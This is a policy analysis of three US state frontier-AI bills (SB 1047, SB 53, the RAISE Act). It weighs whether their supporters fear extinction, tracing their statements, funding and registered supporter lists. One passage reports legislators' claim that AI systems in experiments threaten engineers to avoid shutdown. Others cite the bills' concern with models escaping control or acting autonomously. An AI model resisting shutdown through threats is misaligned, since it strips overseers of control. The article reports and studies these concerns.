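# What the supporters of SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act believed about AI risk

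## What did the three bills require, and what does calling their supporters "doomers" claim?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are three American state bills on the safety of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco authored the two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in New York. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law in 2025, though New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect.

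Opponents of these bills often called supporters "doomers". In the strict sense, a doomer is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The word is mostly derogatory, and people also use it loosely for anyone who wants AI safety rules, so they can shift from the loose sense to the strict one in an argument without anyone noticing. Whether the strict sense fits depends on what the supporters believed. The bills' requirements matter here because someone can support a modest bill without thinking disaster is likely.

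### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses that August, covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

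The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

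Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their cost and size and ignored where companies used them. The public might then feel safe, he argued, even if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that there was a danger, and said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53* (2025), their official analysis of the near-final text. The bill mainly requires disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The state prescribes only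 the topics the framework must cover. Amendments had already removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill also does not require anyone to keep the ability to shut a model down, as the committee had noted in July 2025.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives the same figures for the law as enacted. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after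 he vetoed SB 1047. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), includes joint praise from three of the experts behind the report. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047.

New York's bill started out much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which both houses passed on 12 June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. SB 1047 would have capped its main penalty at 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first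 violation and 30 per cent for repeat violations, which comes to the same sums for a model with $100 million in computing costs. The New York bill did not require a shutdown capability or an outside audit.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She signed only after the legislature had agreed to change it. Berman and Oberfield, in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), thought the changes "dampened considerably" what the bill could reach. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the June text and replaces it with one whose definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53 almost word for word. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March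 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). So a group that endorsed "the RAISE Act" in the summer of 2025 was supporting a ban on dangerous releases that is no longer in the law.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, with over $100 million spent on such training in total | Same as SB 53 |
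| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | $500 million or more | More than $1 billion | $1 billion or more | More than $1 billion |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown ability and outside audit | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 72 hours | 72 hours (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) |
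| Highest fine | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Votes | Senate 32–1; final text 29–9 | Senate 37–0; Assembly 59–7; final text in Senate 29–8 | Senate near-unanimous | Senate 58–1 |
| Outcome | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025, with amendments agreed | Signed 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 |

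None of these votes was close. The bill history in LegiScan's *Comments* (2024) gives the figures for the last Senate vote on SB 1047, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives those for SB 53. Andrews described the New York Senate's June 2025 vote as near-unanimous in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026) records the 58 to 1 vote on the replacement.

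### What "doomer" can mean

People were using the word "doomers" well before SB 1047 reached its final votes. On 15 July 2024, Goldman (2024) wrote in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that the fight might look at first glance like a clash between "accelerationists" and doomers, whom she described as "pessimists pushing for guardrails against AI's alleged 'existential' risk to humanity". She was reporting a stereotype, and added that the issues were more serious than a feud between two camps, but her description is still a fair record of how people understood the term that summer.

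Her article also quotes a jab from Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, which opposed the bill. Someone posted a list of SB 1047's supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that directs money and careers by estimated benefit and has paid for much of the work on extinction risk from AI. Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things." Then on 28 August 2024, a coalition of industry and policy groups asked Newsom for a veto. In a letter excerpted in the Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), the coalition quoted the bill's language on weapons and mass casualties and replied, "These harms are theoretical".

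Neither Tan nor the coalition said "doomer" in these remarks, but they were making points that the word often makes for people. It can carry at least three claims:

- The supporters expect AI to cause human extinction.
- The bills make sense only to someone who expects that.
- A small movement stands behind the bills.

These are separate claims and need different evidence. The best available evidence of what supporters expect is what they said and signed, while showing who stands behind a bill requires evidence about money and organisation. Critics had some evidence of this second kind. Goldman reports that the Center for AI Safety, whose director Dan Hendrycks promoted SB 1047, had funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with well-known ties to effective altruism. But a small movement can start a bill that many people then back for their own reasons. If that happened, the first claim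 could be false of most of SB 1047's supporters even if Tan is right about where the bill came from.

The claim that only a believer in extinction could want these bills can be tested against their texts. The best evidence for it is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the official June 2024 analysis of an earlier draft of that bill. It described the bill as a response to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". It opened with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and it recommended the bill as a strong framework for oversight in the face of that risk. The duty to be able to shut a model down also makes most sense to someone who can imagine a model that resists its operators, though it would be useful against a hijacked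 model too.

The bills' thresholds weaken the claim that their supporters expected human extinction. Fifty deaths or serious injuries is far short of extinction. A single-aisle airliner carries perhaps three times that many people, and nobody assumes that supporters of aviation safety rules expect humanity to die out. Most of the harms that the bills list are familiar crimes and attacks in which AI would be a new instrument or a new perpetrator. The claim looks weak for SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, whose central duty is to publish a plan and follow it, since one could want the same from a chemical company. It has more force against SB 1047, but even there a legislator worried about nothing worse than a biological attack had reason enough to vote yes. Of the 33 California senators who voted in May 2024, 32 supported that bill, and it is implausible that all of them expected the end of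 humanity.

### Four levels of concern

Supporters' statements vary a good deal in what they warn of, so we place each one on a simple scale by the worst outcome it names. The example sentences are invented.

- **Level 0, no catastrophe named:** "Companies that build powerful AI should tell the public how they test it."
- **Level 1, catastrophic harm:** "A future model could help a terrorist make a virus that kills thousands of people."
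- **Level 2, loss of control:** "We could end up with AI systems that work against us and that nobody is able to stop."
- **Level 3, extinction:** "AI could kill every human being."

Catastrophic harm here means mass casualties or very large economic damage, on the order of the thresholds in the bills. Loss of control means an AI system acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop. "Existential risk" is broader than "extinction risk" because it also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation or a future in which humans survive with no power over their fate.

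The scale does not measure probability, which the strict sense of "doomer" depends on. "AI could kill every human being" is a level 3 sentence whether the speaker puts the chance at one in a thousand or nine in ten, but only a speaker near nine in ten is a doomer in the strict sense. A speaker who puts it near one in a thousand may still favour strong rules, on the ordinary principle that a small chance of an enormous loss is worth guarding against.

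At level 1 the label "doomer" doesn't fit for a more basic reason. A person who warns of an AI-assisted biological attack is describing a disaster that nearly everyone would survive, and has not said that it is likely. The harm may also come entirely from human malice, with the AI model doing just what its user asks. People who hold this view often sign the same letters as people who expect extinction, but the view is ordinary among people who plan for floods or terrorism. Newsom expressed it in his own veto message, so a definition of "doomer" that covered everyone who holds it would also cover him.

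Many statements are hard to place on the scale because they report someone else's fear. To take another invented example, a union might write that "leading scientists warn AI could threaten our survival, and lawmakers should listen". This is a borrowed warning, which cites experts' fears without giving the signer's own estimate of the risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used a mild one when it wrote that SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophic harms "that many experts have warned of". The committee went further in its analysis of SB 1047, where its own verdict on the bill repeats the employees' phrase about extinction, still in quotation marks. Even so, a reader cannot tell how likely anyone on the committee thought extinction was. A borrowed warning shows that the signer found the experts credible enough to cite, or at least thought that lawmakers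 would.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

Some individual supporters left a more direct record of their beliefs. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm later co-sponsored SB 1047, published a one-sentence statement that called on the world to prioritise reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", along with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. Several hundred AI researchers, executives and other public figures signed it.

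Concern about extinction was present on both sides of the fight over SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, signed the sentence, and Goldman lists both as supporters of the bill. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed it, but both OpenAI and Google opposed the bill in 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed too. Goldman reports that he said in June 2024 that regulation of the kind in SB 1047 was coming too early, though his company backed SB 53 a year later. Other critics of SB 1047, such as Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun, never signed the sentence.

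A signature on the statement is good evidence that a person takes the possibility of extinction seriously, and it puts them at level 3 in their own right. It does not make them a doomer in the strict sense, because the statement gives no probability and a signer may think the risk is small. A missing signature shows much less, because the center gathered names mainly from AI scientists and other well-known figures. A nurse, a screen actor or the head of a parents' group who backed one of these bills probably never had occasion to sign.

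## Who wrote and sponsored the bills, and do they fear extinction?

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Unlike most people who signed it, he also gave a number for his "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In 2023 he put it above 80 per cent, and he said it had been about 20 per cent two years earlier. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns against building superhuman AI, quotes both figures.

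That makes Hendrycks a doomer in the strict sense, at least as of 2023. His center later helped draft SB 1047 and co-sponsored it through its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The case for the label is strongest here, because someone who thought disaster was the likely outcome led one of the groups behind the bill.

### What Hendrycks expected

A day after the statement appeared, Hendrycks (2023) explained his reasoning to a general audience in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*. He asked readers to imagine a chief executive who gives an AI assistant small jobs such as drafting emails. It does them well, so the executive lets it run the whole inbox, then use the bank accounts, then plan marketing campaigns, while checking its work less and less. Rival companies that hold back fall behind. Eventually, the executive's job is largely nominal, and autonomous AI companies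 run the economy.

The story rests on an argument from evolution. Natural selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads faster when it is fitter, and Hendrycks thinks this includes AI systems. He expects companies to keep the systems that gain influence and earn money, even if that means weaker safeguards, and to drop the more restrained ones. He also expects companies to come to depend on the systems that are hardest to switch off. He wrote that this process, which doesn't require any AI system to be malicious, puts humans on a path to being "supplanted as the earth's dominant species".

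Hendrycks is at level 3 on the concern scale because he signed the statement. The essay alone would put him at level 2, loss of control, since being supplanted isn't quite the same as dying out.

The economist Tyler Cowen reported Hendrycks's estimate in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans* (Marginal Revolution, April 2023). He called Hendrycks "a serious person" but could not see why Hendrycks found his own argument so forceful, and wanted a formal model of the kind that biologists and economists use. That is a reasonable complaint about the estimate, but the label depends on whether Hendrycks believed it.

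A better reason for caution is that an estimate that quadrupled in two years may have moved again by the time lawmakers voted on SB 1047. Another is that a high p(doom) can mean different things. As *If Anyone Builds It* points out, one person may think that nobody can prevent the disaster, while another thinks that people could prevent it but won't. Hendrycks's essay reads more like the second view. He called for regulation and public money for safety research, and he wrote that "we are still in command". He still fits the strict definition, but this view explains why he would bother with a state bill.

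Wiener's language during the campaign was much milder. When the Assembly passed SB 1047 in August 2024, he said "we need workable solutions to mitigate the risk of critical harm" in the press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Taken alone, that is a level 1 statement. Someone who read only the press release would have badly underestimated his fears, so mild wording from the other sponsors doesn't rule out stronger private fears.

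### Who paid the sponsors

Critics linked the Center for AI Safety to effective altruism, and much of its money did come through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to the movement. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million for the center in November 2022, for work on "catastrophic and existential risks". A further $1.43 million followed in February 2023, mainly for a fellowship for philosophers, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023). Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records another $4.03 million in April. Open Philanthropy (2023) described its last payment, $1.87 million that October, as an "exit grant" worth about a year of operating costs.

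These four grants total about $12.5 million. They all went to the center itself, not to the Action Fund that lobbied for SB 1047, and Open Philanthropy made the last one before Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. But the grants paid for a year of the center's operating costs from October 2023, a period that includes almost the whole campaign.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to work on AI risk, also backed the Action Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him and other donors to make, lists more than $3 million for the Action Fund in its 2023 and 2024 rounds. It also lists money for Encode and the Secure AI Project, two other bill sponsors.

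| Recipient | Donor or grant-maker | Date or funding round | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $5,160,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | February 2023 | $1,433,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | April 2023 | $4,025,729 |
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | October 2023 | $1,866,559 |
| Center for AI Safety | Jaan Tallinn | 2023 | $931,000 |
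| Center for AI Safety | Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $2,446,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $289,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Jaan Tallinn | 2023 | $420,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $2,621,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $772,000 |
| Encode | Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $50,000 |
| Encode | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $516,000 |
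| Secure AI Project | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $383,000 |

Whether Tallinn's money counts as effective-altruist money is partly a matter of definition. The same list includes repeated grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, but also $1 million for the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and $300,000 for the statistics website Our World in Data. His grants to Encode and the other groups show that a donor worried about extinction thought they were useful. They don't show that everyone at the groups shares his worry, and they are weaker evidence about Encode, which has many other funders.

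Economic Security California Action, the remaining sponsor, does not appear on the list between 2023 and 2026.

### CalCompute and the joined wish lists

Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that campaigns on economic power, co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Its involvement makes it hard to argue that a single movement was behind these bills.

After Newsom's veto, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote a history of the SB 1047 fight on Astral Codex Ten, drawing mostly on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. Alexander counts himself in the AI safety camp, and he joked that the economic group "isn't part of our conspiracy". By his account, the economic group came up with CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster where academics and others could train socially useful AI models without needing money from investors. He wrote that "apparently someone made some kind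 of deal", and that both groups' wish lists ended up in one bill.

He had this second-hand, as his "apparently" indicates, but the bill does look like two proposals joined together. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of the March 2024 draft, describes a long list of safety duties for developers and then a plan for CalCompute that could have been a separate bill. Consultants would have studied who owns the existing computing power, what a public cluster would cost and whether it might help to keep technology professionals in public jobs. They would also have looked at the safe deployment of large models, but the rest of the plan has little to do with catastrophe.

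Teri Olle, the group's director, talked mainly about power and access. Senator Scott Wiener's August 2024 release quotes her as wanting to hold big technology companies to account for their "outsized influence and unchecked power". When Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, she welcomed a law that would spread the benefits of AI beyond "a handful of tech corporations and their investors", in Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). She also said that SB 1047 would prevent "serious harm" and praised the safety standards in SB 53. But she named no catastrophe in any of these statements, so her group belongs at level 0.

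This is strong evidence that someone could help write these bills without expecting extinction. It is weaker evidence that the group wanted the safety rules for their own sake, because if Alexander is right about a deal, the group may have accepted them partly to get CalCompute.

### Encode and the Secure AI Project

Teenagers founded Encode, then called Encode Justice, to give young people a voice in AI policy. It co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* quotes Encode's vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, on the day of the SB 1047 veto. Gandhi warned that AI systems might soon cause "catastrophic harm to society", such as disruption of the financial system, a shutdown of the power grid and the creation of biological weapons. He gave this level 1 warning as his own view.

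By the summer of 2025 Encode sounded calmer. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, said in a press release from Encode (2025) that SB 53 reflected a "common-sense consensus" on transparency. The gravest warnings in the release came from the scientists it quoted, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Encode evidently thought those warnings would help the bill, but it was quoting others, so they don't move it up the scale.

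Encode has a mix of funders. Its *Donate* page lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* page confirms general support for Encode that year. Encode also lists the Heising-Simons Foundation, America's Promise Alliance, and Archewell, the foundation of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. It refuses money from corporations and from executives at leading AI companies, but accepts donations from those companies' ordinary employees.

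The Secure AI Project took the place of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the sponsors of SB 53, but its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had been policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. He also has very close ties to effective altruism. According to a profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He pledged half of his after-tax income until retirement. He later oversaw much of Open Philanthropy's grants on global catastrophes and ran the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until FTX collapsed in November 2022.

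The claim that a small movement stood behind these bills holds up fairly well for this sponsor, but the claim about extinction is harder to support from what the project said. In Encode's July 2025 release, Thomas Woodside, the project's other co-founder quoted in the campaign, praised SB 53 for giving "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure". That statement is level 0, while the project's stated purpose, to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI, is closer to level 1. Beckstead's career suggests that he takes larger dangers seriously, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks they are.

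### Wiener, Bores and Gounardes

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, seems to have got the idea for SB 1047 from people who worried about AI. He attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed AI's future, according to a New York Times report that Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander adds that a former girlfriend of Alexander's explained AI risk to Wiener and heard months later that Wiener had taken it seriously.

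Wiener's own statements stay at level 1. In August 2024 he told KQED, in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that he was only requiring companies to do the safety testing they had already promised. After the veto he said in a statement that California should act "before a catastrophe occurs". His office listed the harms as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and "automated crime". He also spoke of corporate decisions that affect "the future of the planet". That could hint at something worse, but a politician might say much the same about oil companies, and it is too vague to count as a warning of extinction.

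Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, came somewhat closer to level 2. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and Spence (2025) wrote that leading companies had already released models that could help people develop dangerous viruses. They added that in experiments AI systems often threaten engineers to avoid being shut down. The second point describes AI acting against its operators, but they did not claim that it would succeed or that people would be unable to stop it. The worst outcome they named was "catastrophic harm to the public", which is level 1. They drew a comparison with building codes and inspections for asbestos and lead. Bores wrote the piece with Wayne Spence, who leads a public employees' union, so the wording was not his alone.

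Andrew Gounardes carried the RAISE Act in the New York Senate. The version that passed in June 2025 dealt with mass casualties and very large damage, so he presumably took level 1 harms seriously. The text does not show whether he feared anything beyond that.

### Calvin's Terminator argument

The sponsors' most direct reply to the label came from Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund during the SB 1047 campaign and later moved to Encode. He told KQED in August 2024 that people did not need to believe "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios are plausible" to support the bill. He said generative AI could also help hackers or foreign states take down critical infrastructure or design and use biological weapons.

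One way to test Calvin's claim is to remove everything in the bill that depends on an AI system acting on its own and see how much is left. The March 2024 draft is a harder test than the bill that passed because it was stricter, though the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis shows that it covered much the same harms. Of the harms the draft named, only autonomous crime by a model requires an AI system that acts on its own.

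Most of the duties in the draft also make sense if the only worry is people misusing AI. The draft required developers to protect their models against theft and tampering, and to consider what a model could do after outside experts had trained it further, which matters if a terrorist group gets hold of one. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters had to check who their customers were. A whistleblower at an AI company would be useful whatever the danger was.

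Calvin's argument doesn't fit well with one rule in the draft, which barred some developers from beginning to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, "or the covered model itself", could use its dangerous abilities to cause critical harm. The matching rule on public release mentioned only people. Whoever wrote the training rule was thinking about a model that might do enormous damage before any customer used it. This is the closest the draft comes to a Terminator scenario, and it fits what Hendrycks had written about losing control.

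Without that rule and the clause on autonomous crime, SB 1047 would still be a substantial bill about weapons and cyberattacks. So Calvin was right that someone could support it without finding the Terminator plausible. But that doesn't explain why his own organisation wanted the bill, and Hendrycks's reasons plainly went beyond hackers.

Calvin's point also doesn't answer every critic. Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist, complained to KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" instead of the risks of actual applications. A mass-casualty attack with an AI-designed weapon was also hypothetical in 2024, so a sceptic could accept Calvin's point and still oppose the bill. But that disagreement would be about how much AI helps attackers, and people could take either side without being doomers.

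Supporters sometimes blurred the distinction between extinction and smaller catastrophes. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander introduced SB 1047 as a bill to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". Later in the post, he objected that Newsom had missed the bill's real motivation, and gave bioterrorism as an example. He saw no conflict, because he counts AI-assisted bioterrorism, war between great powers and even inequality as "smaller" existential risks. He also cheerfully called his own side "AI doomers". An opponent who took those words at face value would conclude that the bill was about extinction.

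## Which organisations are on the official lists of supporters?

Only four outside organisations sponsored the two California bills, but dozens more backed them. When a California legislative committee considers a bill, the committee's staff publish an analysis that ends with a list of the organisations that registered support or opposition. These lists are the closest thing to an official record of who was on each side.

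On 18 June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 39 supporters of SB 1047, including its three co-sponsors. The same committee (2025) listed 56 supporters of SB 53 on 11 September 2025. Encode appears three times in the SB 53 list, as Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice, so the list contains 54 different organisations.

### Sorting the names

The tables below group organisations by main purpose, judged from their names and best-known work. A nonprofit counts as an AI safety group if it works mainly on the safety of advanced AI or on extreme risks from it, even if it is based at a university. Companies and investment funds count as companies, whatever their founders' concerns about AI. A few organisations, such as Denizen and Paper Farms, are listed under companies as a best guess because it is hard to tell from their names what they do.

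| Main purpose | SB 1047, June 2024 | Share | SB 53, September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety or existential risk | 13 | 33% | 13 | 24% |
| Unions | 1 | 3% | 3 | 6% |
| Children, families and youth | 1 | 3% | 14 | 26% |
| Privacy and technology accountability | 0 | 0% | 10 | 19% |
| Other civic groups | 3 | 8% | 4 | 7% |
| Companies and investors | 20 | 51% | 8 | 15% |
| Universities | 1 | 3% | 2 | 4% |
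| Total | 39 | | 54 | |

The shares are rounded, so they don't add up to exactly 100 per cent. The full sorting is as follows.

| Main purpose | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety or existential risk | AI Safety Student Team (Harvard), Apart Research, Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Civic AI Security Program, FAR AI, Kira Center for AI Risks & Impacts, MIT AI Alignment, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, Nonlinear, Redwood Research, Safe AI Future, The Future Society | AI Futures Project, AI Lab Watch, Apart Research, Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Center for AI Policy, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Existential Risk Observatory, Future of Life Institute, Nonlinear, Redwood Research, Secure AI Future, Secure AI Project |
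| Unions | SEIU California | California Federation of Labor Unions, District Council of Iron Workers, SEIU California |
| Children, families and youth | Encode Justice | All Girls Allowed, Center for Youth and AI, Children's Advocacy Institute, Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Encode, InnovateEDU, Mothers Against Media Addiction, NoSo November, Parents Television and Media Council, ParentsTogether Action, Rights4Girls, Young People's Alliance, Youth Power Project |
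| Privacy and technology accountability | None | AI Policy Tracker, Center for AI and Digital Policy, Center for Digital Democracy, Oakland Privacy, Public Interest Privacy Center, Tech Oversight California, TechEquity Action, The Midas Project, The Signals Network, Transparency Coalition.ai |
| Other civic groups | Economic Security Project Action, Indivisible CA StateStrong, Latino Community Foundation | AI for Animals, Economic Security California Action, Frontlines Foundation, Indivisible California StateStrong |
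| Companies and investors | AE Studio, Causative Labs, Denizen, Depict.ai, Elicit, Enh Alpha, Fathom Radiant, General Agents, General Proximity, Gladstone AI, Higher Ground Labs, Lionheart Ventures, Loveable Labs, Momentum, Mythos Ventures, New Media Studio, Normative, Panoplia Laboratories, Paper Farms, White Space Marketing Group | Anthropic, Depict.ai, EarningsStream, Elicit, Eon Systems, Momentum, Scorecard, Trevi Digital Assets Fund |
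| Universities | Chapman University | The Brandes Lab at NYU, University of California |

AI safety groups were a third of the registered supporters of SB 1047 and about a quarter of those of SB 53. But the SB 1047 figure depends heavily on whether we count the twenty companies, most of them small and little known, whose names give almost no indication of why they signed up. Without companies, AI safety groups are 13 of the 19 remaining supporters of SB 1047 (68 per cent) and 13 of the 46 remaining supporters of SB 53 (28 per cent). So a critic had a good case in June 2024 for describing the nonprofits behind SB 1047 as mostly one movement, but by September 2025 that was no longer a fair description of the nonprofits behind SB 53.

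### Names that fit the label and names that don't

Some of these organisations exist because their founders take the risk of human extinction seriously. The Existential Risk Observatory and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, both on the SB 53 list, are named after existential risk. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. Redwood Research, which backed both bills, studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their operators. MIT AI Alignment, on the SB 1047 list, is a student group concerned with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

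Some of the listed supporters work mainly on issues other than AI. The Latino Community Foundation, which supports Latino-led organisations in California, backed SB 1047. Common Sense Media, which reviews films, games and apps for parents, backed SB 53, as did the Iron Workers union. The companies on the lists are also varied. Normative sells software for tracking carbon emissions, and Higher Ground Labs invests in technology for progressive political campaigns.

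The committee quoted part of a joint letter supporting SB 1047 from "labs, startups, and other entities including The Future Society". It did not print the signatures, but many of the twenty companies probably signed. The quoted part describes the bill as a set of clear standards that would keep California a leader in AI. It mentions no catastrophe, so it rates level 0 on the concern scale, though the rest of the letter might rate higher.

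### How much the doubtful cases matter

A stricter definition of AI safety organisations would exclude four of those in that group. The Future Society works on AI policy in general, and the Civic AI Security Program shows the public what current AI systems can do. Among SB 53's supporters, one could count the Center for Human-Compatible AI as part of its university and the Center for AI Policy as a technology policy group.

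A looser sorting would move more organisations in. Encode is the most obvious candidate because some of its money comes from donors worried about extinction. Five companies on the SB 1047 list also have ties to AI safety:

- Gladstone AI wrote a report commissioned by the US State Department that warned of an "extinction-level" threat.
- AE Studio does alignment research alongside its ordinary software business.
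- Elicit grew out of a nonprofit that worked on alignment.
- Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures invest partly in AI safety.

For SB 53, the looser sorting adds Encode, Elicit, Anthropic, AI for Animals, AI Policy Tracker and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises.

| AI safety groups as a share of supporters | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict sorting | 11 of 39 (28%) | 11 of 54 (20%) |
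| Main sorting | 13 of 39 (33%) | 13 of 54 (24%) |
| Loose sorting | 19 of 39 (49%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

If one more company turned out to have such ties, the loose figure for SB 1047 would rise above half. That is quite possible, given how little is known about some of the companies, so the "third" in the main sorting is not very reliable. The result for SB 53 is more reliable, because even the loose sorting leaves almost two-thirds of its supporters outside AI safety.

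### Newcomers to SB 53

Only 11 organisations appear on both the SB 1047 and SB 53 lists, assuming that Safe AI Future and Secure AI Future are the same group. Both lists have 13 AI safety groups, but nine of those on the SB 53 list are new. Seventeen of the 20 companies that supported SB 1047 are not on the SB 53 list. The big increases were in children's, family and youth groups, which went from 1 to 14, and privacy and technology groups, which went from none to 10. One of the new privacy groups, Oakland Privacy, had been willing to support SB 1047 only if Wiener amended it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had taken the same position, but it did not register support for SB 53.

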